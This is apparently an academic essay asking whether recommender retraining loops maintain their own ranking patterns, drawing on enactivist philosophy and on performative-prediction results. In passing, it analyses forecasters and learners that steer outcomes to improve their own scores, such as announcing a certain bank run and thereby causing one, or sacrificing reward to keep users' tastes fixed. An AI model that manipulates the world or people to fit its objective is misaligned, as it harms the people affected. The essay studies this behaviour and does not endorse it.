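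Even with constant variation, steering can leave the pattern less secure than plain retraining does. Suppose a faulty batch of data has lowered the prediction from 2 minutes to 1. People then watch for 1.25 minutes, so plain retraining raises the prediction and eventually restores it to 2. A learner that follows the full slope in small steps lowers the prediction instead. Near 1, each extra minute of prediction adds 1.25 minutes of viewing, so raising the prediction would widen the gap between the two. This learner settles at 0.5, the threshold from which plain retraining moves away. It returns to 2 only from predictions above about 1.21, whereas plain retraining does so from any prediction above 0.5.

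At 0.5 the learner would actively correct disturbances that retraining would amplify, much as a cyclist keeps a bicycle upright. But the correction keeps the predictions accurate, and the high pattern is lost as a result.

A bank run shows the same separation between low loss and survival. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers react, and the actual probability becomes

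p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast is exactly right at 10%, 60% or 90%. Retraining would move any forecast that starts below 60% toward 10%, and any that starts above 60% toward 90%. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the loss does not indicate whether the bank is likely to survive.

A forecaster that knew the formula and minimised its expected squared error would announce that a run is certain, rather than choose either one. That announcement raises the actual probability of a run to 94.6% and gives an expected squared error of 0.054, compared with 0.078 for the best forecast at the safe end, about 3%. The forecaster would push the bank towards failure only because the response curve happens to make a failing bank slightly more predictable.

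Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast between the extremes that maximises the expected score is almost never exactly accurate. When an event has only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a different scoring rule can bring the score-maximising forecast as close as desired to an accurate one. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this.

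An objective based on engagement would favour the cooking pattern only because it brings two minutes of viewing rather than none. A learner with this objective would push the clips' prominence well past the stable level, because more prominence always brings a little more viewing. It would also replace the cooking clips with travel clips if those could bring three minutes in the same position.

### An objective that happens to need the pattern

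One could reply that a learner can act to maintain a pattern without having it as a goal. Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell swims towards food without measuring its own condition, and its behaviour still counts as following its norm because it needs food. If a recommender's reward similarly depends on a pattern, a capable learner will do what keeps the pattern going.

The music listeners in Shashidhar and colleagues' model are a better case for this reply than the cooking clips. A service can restore the clips' prominence whenever it likes, so it has little reason to protect them through a bad period. But in the listener model, a niche group that has stopped visiting completely never returns. Suppose that better recommendations for the niche group would lose the service one unit of engagement a week for ten weeks, and that keeping the group would then gain it half a unit a week. The service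 would recover the lost engagement after 20 more weeks. A short-sighted learner would let the group go, but a far-sighted one might act before the decline became irreversible. This would look very much like adaptivity, because the learner would give up some reward now to turn the system away from a limit it hadn't yet reached.

Designers can also make preserving a pattern part of the objective. Carroll and colleagues' third recommender earned part of its score from content that suited people's initial tastes, and it kept their tastes much closer to where they had started. They warn that a system scored only on initial tastes would act to stop people from changing. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish removing a learner's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. Only a learner with an incentive to preserve preferences would resist a change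 from another source.

A learner could in effect defend a pattern. To test for this, researchers could temporarily weaken the pattern and watch whether the learner gives up some of its current score to restore it, and whether it does so sooner when conditions are getting worse. They would need to compare it with a plainly retrained model under the same conditions, because retraining also restores some patterns without defending them. If context swapping then stopped the learner from giving up score, its own future reward must have been driving the behaviour. Researchers could also offer another pattern that brought the same reward but required the learner to give up less score. A learner that switched would have been protecting its reward, and would have maintained the old pattern only while it was the best way to get that reward.

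*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which outsiders disturb a working recommender. The system rarely shows a user a certain category of content, so the user produces little data about it, and the system may keep its policy even if its estimate of the user's taste is wrong. A temporary campaign that shows more of the category generates new responses, and the feed changes because the system learns from them. On this account, the old policy lasted because the system lacked contrary data and changed once the data arrived, as one would expect from plain retraining. A system that acted to preserve its policy would have had to counteract the campaign, for example by showing the category less often afterwards than the users' responses justified.

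## Does optimisation from outside rule out self-maintenance?

A plainly retrained recommender can restore a ranking pattern after a disturbance, though it does nothing to defend the pattern when conditions get worse. A sceptic could go further and deny that the pattern restores itself at all, because a training program does the restoring, and people wrote that program and decide when to run it. The argument has four steps:

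1. A pattern maintains itself only if it renews the mechanisms that produce it.
2. In a retraining loop, a training procedure renews the model's parameters. The procedure consists of a loss, an optimiser (the algorithm that searches for the parameters with the lowest loss), a schedule and some hardware.
3. The training procedure does not depend on the pattern, and would run in the same way if the pattern disappeared.
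4. Therefore the procedure maintains the pattern, and the pattern does not maintain itself.

Nobody appears to have published this argument about performative prediction, but enactivists have made a similar one about language models. Whether the argument succeeds depends on which mechanisms a pattern has to renew to count as self-maintaining.

### What depends on what

The invented service that promotes cooking clips is a good test case because, at its high stable point, the model's influence produces all of the viewing. The pattern in this example is the continuing prominence of the clips.

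| Part of the loop | Does the pattern need it? | Does it need the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters that give a high prediction | Yes | Yes, because retraining would otherwise replace them |
| Time people spend watching the clips | Yes | Yes, because nobody finds the clips otherwise |
| Records of this viewing in the log | Yes | Yes |
| Loss and optimiser | Yes | No |
| Retraining schedule | Yes | No |
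| Servers and electricity | Yes | Only through the company's income |
| Engineers and managers | Yes | Only through the company's income |

The pattern and the first three parts depend on one another in a circle, and the other parts lie outside it. The enactive rule for drawing boundaries therefore places the loss and the optimiser in the pattern's environment. Depending on something in the environment does not by itself rule out self-maintenance, since a bacterium also depends on sugar it did not make.

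The sceptic can answer that sugar is only a raw material, which the bacterium's own enzymes turn into new parts. In a retraining loop, the viewing records are the raw material, and a training procedure outside the model turns them into new parameters. The model therefore lacks a counterpart to the enzymes, which is a more serious gap than lacking its own source of fuel.

### A language model and its own output

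In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three enactive conditions of agency to language models such as those behind ChatGPT and conclude that these models are not autonomous agents.

On individuality, Barandiaran and Almendros object that a language model is not the product of its own activity and that its activity does not even affect it directly. Once training is complete, using the model does not change it, and only the text of the conversation carries over from one step to the next. They compare the model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They also find it hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the network itself, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

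The model also lacks norms of its own, because acting badly does not put it at risk of breaking down, and its loss function is "completely extrinsic to the operations of the system". It partly meets the condition of being an active source of its interactions. A prompt starts it, but it then feeds its output back into its input, and engineers can extend this loop with tools and planning.

Retraining on induced data changes part of this conclusion. A recommender's rankings influence the log used to train the next model, so its activity does affect later parameters. But each deployed model keeps its own parameters until the company replaces them. Any claim of self-maintenance therefore has to be about the series of models, or a pattern that they share.

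Some language models learn from model output too. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how the company DeepSeek used a large model to write about 800,000 examples of reasoning, then trained smaller models on them. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a set of principles, then learns to produce the revised versions. The model's activity helps shape its later parameters, but people write the principles.

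The recommender is in the same position, which partly answers the objection about individuality. But it doesn't separate itself from its surroundings as a cell does, and its loss comes from outside even when much of its data doesn't.

### Would the same test exclude habits?

Egbert and Barandiaran wrote the rule by which their simulated robot's nodes gain and lose weight, and the robot could not change it. If a learning rule set from outside excludes self-maintenance, the robot had no habits, and they were wrong to call one of its behaviours a clear example of a habit.

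The same difficulty arises with human habits. Touch typing strengthens particular connections in the brain, but it does not create the brain's general ability to strengthen connections through use, which a typist could keep after giving up typing. A test that requires each pattern to renew the whole learning mechanism would therefore exclude typing as well as the recommender's rankings.

An enactivist can reply that an animal's habits, taken together, maintain the body whose brain makes them all possible. Typing doesn't keep anyone alive, but regular eating, drinking and sleeping do. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese take this view, in which each habit depends on a network of habits and the network depends on a living body.

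They review a second robot model, inspired by diabetes, that shows how such a connection could arise. The simulated robot had a blood-sugar level that it could sense. In several trials, only habits that kept blood sugar within its limits lasted, because a behaviour can repeat only if the robot's interaction with its surroundings is reliable. People still wrote the learning rule, but the habits helped maintain the blood-sugar level that their own stability depended on.

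Not every habit supports the body. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese mention a person who died of exhaustion after playing an online game for two days without a break. Harmful habits can last only as long as other habits, or other people, keep the person alive. The enactive reply therefore holds for the set of habits as a whole, but not necessarily for each habit.

A similar defence can be made for the recommender. No single ranking pattern keeps the service running, but together the patterns attract the viewing that pays for servers and engineers. If cooking clips lost their prominence, travel clips might take their place with little effect on the company. But the company might have to close the service if every pattern failed at once.

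People decide to spend the income on retraining, whereas an animal's body uses food to repair its brain without anyone's approval. The comparison with habits shows that requiring one pattern to renew all the machinery of learning is too strict. But if the recommender's patterns support that machinery only through the company's decisions, any self-maintaining system must include the company.

### Flames, tornadoes and convection

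A candle flame maintains itself in a weaker sense. It keeps itself supplied with wax vapour and fresh air, but it can't look for more wax when the candle runs low. The philosopher Mark Bickhard used this example to distinguish systems that help maintain their own conditions from systems that can also switch to a different activity when conditions change, as a swimming bacterium does.

Barandiaran (2025) draws a similar contrast in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, using tornadoes and Bénard cells, the regular currents that form in a thin layer of liquid over a heat source. The currents carry heat upwards faster than the still liquid did, and the overall pattern keeps the molecules moving together. The currents vanish if the heat stops, just as a tornado disappears if the weather changes and can do nothing to keep itself going.

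An experimenter controls the heat under a Bénard cell from outside, much as a company controls retraining. Barandiaran still thinks it reasonable to speak of "self"-organisation, because the pattern results from activity within the liquid and nothing outside specifies it. By this standard, a system that gets its energy from outside can still have a minimal kind of self-maintenance, unless something outside also specifies its pattern.

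It is debatable whether a training procedure gives such instructions. A loss based on watch time contains no term for cooking. In the model of a recommender with two items, the same training rule can lead to a strong taste for either one, so the procedure does not specify in advance which it will be. But when feedback is weak, the loss and the viewers' responses together determine a single stable model.

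But a training program is quite different from the heat under a pan, which has almost no structure. An optimiser compares predictions with millions of records and calculates a separate change for every parameter. Even if it doesn't select the pattern, it does highly organised work that the pattern can't do for itself.

Barandiaran also distinguishes structures that stay as they are once formed, such as rocks, from structures that need a constant flow of energy. He places robots and other machines with the first kind and notes that they need people to design them and keep them in existence. A file of parameters also belongs with the first kind, since it can sit on a disk for years. The circulation of rankings, viewing and retraining is more like a flame, which needs a constant flow. But a company can switch off its service for a night and resume from the same file in the morning, whereas a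 flame that goes out doesn't relight itself.

### Closure of constraints

A stricter standard comes from a dispute over the enactive definition of autonomy. The definition requires a closed network of processes that would run down without one another. In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) argues that the definition is too easy to satisfy. Her example is a robot playing swingball, a game in which players hit a ball on a string around a pole. The ball stops unless the robot hits it, and the robot moves its arm only when the ball comes past, so the two processes depend on each other and meet the definition. If the robot also adjusted its stroke to the wind, the pair would begin to look adaptive. The Earth's water cycle meets the definition as well. Nave does not think any of these systems should count as autonomous.

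The swingball game differs from an organism in two ways. The robot gets its power through a cord, and nothing in the game helps secure that supply. The robot and the ball also stay intact when the game stops, whereas an organism's parts fall apart without the activity that renews them.

Nave therefore prefers a definition from Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio called closure of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being changed by it while that process lasts. An enzyme, for instance, speeds up a chemical reaction and is still there afterwards. Over a longer period the enzyme breaks down and the cell's ribosomes, which also need replacing, have to build another. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends directly on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it.

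An enzyme catalyses many reactions without being used up, and is later replaced. Similarly, a recommender's parameters shape many rankings without changing, until retraining replaces them. But the training program builds the new parameters, and engineers maintain that program. This chain of dependence leads away from the parameters to a company's staff, whereas the equivalent chain in a cell eventually leads back to the enzyme.

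Nave discusses a partly automated system that comes closer to depending on its own success. The control centre of Britain's National Grid keeps the power lines at 400 kilovolts and itself runs on electricity. If it failed to do this for long enough, its backup generators would run out of fuel and it would stop. But its transistors and wires would survive, and it could resume once the power returned. A ranking pattern does even less to maintain the conditions it depends on, because it makes almost no difference to whether the servers have electricity.

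Closure of constraints gives the sceptic the clearest reason to deny that a retraining loop maintains itself. It also seems to exclude Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated robot, whose wheels and sensors never decay. Anyone who adopts this standard therefore can't use that robot's habits as an example of self-maintenance that recommenders fail to match. Animal habits might still qualify because living tissue produces them, but this needs further argument, since the definition starts from the chemistry of cells.

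### Which unit maintains itself?

Even if the model does not maintain itself, something larger might, and the viewer is one candidate. *Enacting Media* (Fingerhut, 2021) describes "artifactual habits", such as the ways people have learned to watch films or use digital media. The person and the medium shape such a habit together, and it forms again each time the person uses the medium. Watching recommended cooking clips every evening could be a habit of this kind. Unlike the model, it belongs to a living body that the person's other habits sustain. The model's parameters would then be part of the surroundings that support the habit, like a trail that makes it easier to cross a field.

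But a ranking can outlast the habits that support it. Suppose a tenth of the people who watch cooking clips lose interest each month and the same number of new viewers replace them. After two years, only about 8% of the original viewers would remain, yet the clips could have kept their position throughout, and no individual's habit would fully explain why the ranking lasted.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, consider a much larger unit they call the data product, which includes the model, the data pipeline, retraining, the people who act on the predictions and the institution around them. They regard it as one adaptive system that changes together with whatever it models. One of their examples is a Mexican social-services system, whose choice of households to help changes the household records it later uses.

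The members of such a unit choose its loss and schedule, so these are no longer outside it. This weakens the objection that the optimisation comes from outside, but it does not show that the unit maintains itself, because a system can adapt and still depend on others for its survival. De Unánue and Sobrino also argue that institutions should respond to performativity through continuous involvement rather than by seeking an equilibrium. In the larger system they describe, a stable model would be at most a temporary state.

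*Toward an Enactive Conception of Productive Practices* (Di Paolo, Lawler and Vaccari, 2023) offers a test of which parts belong together. A part is separable if losing its particular relations to the rest would not much change how it works or strongly affect the rest. A computer chip is separable from the calculations it performs because it works the same way for all of them. If it overheats, however, its surroundings change how it works. By this test, the servers and the training program are separable from the cooking pattern. Viewers are harder to separate, especially if the feed has changed what they enjoy.

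Two traditional crafts illustrate the difference between working with an agent and using an active material. The Khasi people of north-eastern India make bridges by guiding the roots of living trees across streams. The tree strengthens and renews the bridge over many years, and the builders have to adapt to how it grows. To make lime mortar, by contrast, a person burns limestone for several hours and then adds water. Heat and chemical reactions cause most of the change, but Di Paolo and colleagues do not count these materials as agents. Plain retraining is more like making mortar, because engineers set the conditions, let the optimiser run and step in again between runs.

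Di Paolo and colleagues allow that an organisation combining production, training and exchange may operate as an "agency" that no individual member controls. A video company might qualify, since it earns money, repairs its servers, hires engineers and revises its own loss functions. If the company is the self-maintaining unit, the optimisation happens inside it. But the company can survive without any particular ranking, so its self-maintenance doesn't make the cooking pattern self-maintaining, just as an animal's survival doesn't make each of its movements a habit.

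### Do norms need a community?

All these versions of self-maintenance accept that a living thing can have norms without belonging to a society. Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2013) reject this in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, where their targets include Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell. Their example is a heavy smoker who is disposed to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. After a doctor tells him that smoking will probably damage his lungs, he still has the disposition, but a norm now restrains it. A bacterium also has dispositions, but they argue that it has no norms because nobody can correct it.

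Heras-Escribano and colleagues support this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2 and answers correctly up to 1,000, then says that 1,000 + 2 is 1,004. He explains that he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1,000, then 4 up to 2,000" and has followed it all along. Any behaviour would be correct under some such interpretation, so for an agent alone, seeming right would be the same as being right. They conclude that following a norm requires a community that shares criteria and can correct its members, and that a cell therefore can't make a mistake, even when it fails to survive.

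Unlike a bacterium, a recommender has a community around it, the engineers, who share a standard (the loss) and correct models that do badly by it. But the model can't distinguish meeting this standard from seeming to meet it, so the norm belongs to the engineers. A performatively stable model is a little like the pupil, because the data it helped produce may not show whether the cooking clips deserved their prominence. To find out, the engineers would need an independent check, such as data from randomly placed videos.

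Enactivists do not appear to have answered this paper directly, but Di Paolo and colleagues' account suggests a reply. They use "normativity" broadly, to mean that an organism is not indifferent to what happens to it, because some events threaten its continued existence. On their account, social norms develop later, as people build up ways of acting together, so a community adds new norms to the lives of beings for whom things already matter. One could add that correction would have no effect on a pupil who cared about nothing.

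Heras-Escribano and colleagues accept that a cell's behaviour is directed at goals and can succeed or fail, but they think that calling this a norm confuses two things. Whether they are right matters less for the retraining loop, which has no norms of its own on either account. The engineers set its standard, and losing a ranking does not threaten anything to which the ranking matters. A pattern could still help to sustain itself without norms, as a flame does.

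### Four interventions

Experiments can show what a ranking pattern depends on, even if people disagree about which kind of dependence counts as "self-maintenance". The table gives the results to expect if the pattern of cooking clips is only an equilibrium, and those to expect if the model's effects, the users' habits or the whole company sustain it.

| Intervention | Only an equilibrium | Model's effects | Users' habits | Whole company |
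|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise positions but keep retraining | Model moves to the best fit for the new data | Pattern fades as new logs replace old ones | Pattern fades as tastes change | Staff bring the old positions back |
| Erase the weights but keep the logs | Retraining finds the same optimum | Pattern returns, but not if the logs go too | Pattern returns even without the logs | Staff restore a backup or retrain |
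| Change the loss | Model moves to the new optimum | Pattern weakens, then collapses beyond some limit | People go on looking for the clips | Staff reverse the change if viewing falls |
| Stop retraining | Model stays the same and slowly goes out of date | Pattern stays, but nothing repairs it | Tastes last while the ranking supports them | Staff restart retraining if results suffer |

Real patterns will often have several causes, and randomising positions can separate them. Suppose the average number of minutes that people watch cooking clips is

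1 + 0.4 × (last round's viewing) + 0.4 × (current prediction).

Retraining sets each prediction equal to the last round's viewing, so viewing settles at 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 minutes. The first term is the stable signal, the second comes from tastes people have acquired, and the third from prominence.

If random positions remove the effect of prominence, viewing falls from 5 minutes to 3 in the first round, then to 2.2 and 1.88, and approaches 1.67. The immediate loss of 2 minutes measures the model's current influence. The slower loss of another 1.33 minutes measures the tastes that earlier promotion had built up. The remaining 1.67 minutes come from the signal and the tastes it supports without any promotion. Randomising positions is the closest equivalent to blocking the robot's path, because it stops the behaviour while new data continue to overwrite the old parameters. To limit the cost, a company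 could randomise only the cooking clips, in one region with its own model.

Erasing the model's parameters tests whether the pattern is stored only in the model. In the example, retraining on the saved log gives a prediction of 5 minutes again, so the pattern was also stored in the log. Deleting the robot's nodes would have destroyed its habit, because the robot kept no separate log of its movements.

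If the company erased the logs as well and started again from a prediction of 0, people's remaining tastes and the signal would give 3 minutes of viewing. Viewing would rise to 3.4 and then 3.72 minutes in the next two rounds, and would climb back to 5. The earlier version of the cooking service, which had a threshold and no signal, would stay at 0. Erasing everything therefore distinguishes a pattern that the environment will recreate from one that depends on its own history. Two training runs of a large neural network on the same log can give different models, so researchers would first have to check how much the results vary between ordinary runs.

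In the version with a threshold, the company can also destroy the pattern by changing the loss. When the ceiling on viewing time is 2.5 minutes, the high prediction is 2. If engineers add a penalty of 0.2 times the squared prediction, the prediction settles at about 1.33. If they raise the multiplier to 0.3, it falls to 0, although viewers respond as before. A sceptic and a defender would expect the same numbers but could interpret them differently. The sceptic would say that the pattern existed only because the loss allowed it. The defender could compare the change to a shortage of food, since every self-maintaining system needs conditions that it doesn't control.

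They would also interpret the end of retraining differently. The ranking would remain because its parameters would still be on the disk. By Nave's standard, this counts against self-maintenance, since the structure lasts without the activity. An enactivist could object that stopping retraining also stops the replacement of old parameters, so stopping it is like freezing the weights of the robot's nodes and doesn't test whether the pattern would run down. Stopping retraining does remove the loop's ability to repair itself. If a fault then lowered the prediction from 5 minutes to 3 in the first example, the prediction would stay at 3 and viewing would settle at about 3.67. With retraining, both would return to 5.

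Researchers could also reverse the experiment by disturbing the pattern and watching whether the loss, the schedule and the staff's decisions change. If these stayed the same while cooking clips disappeared, they would be independent of the pattern, as the sceptic claims. If engineers changed the loss to bring the clips back, the company would be acting as part of the loop. Replacing the cooking clips with equally profitable travel clips would show whether the engineers were protecting the cooking pattern or only the company's income.
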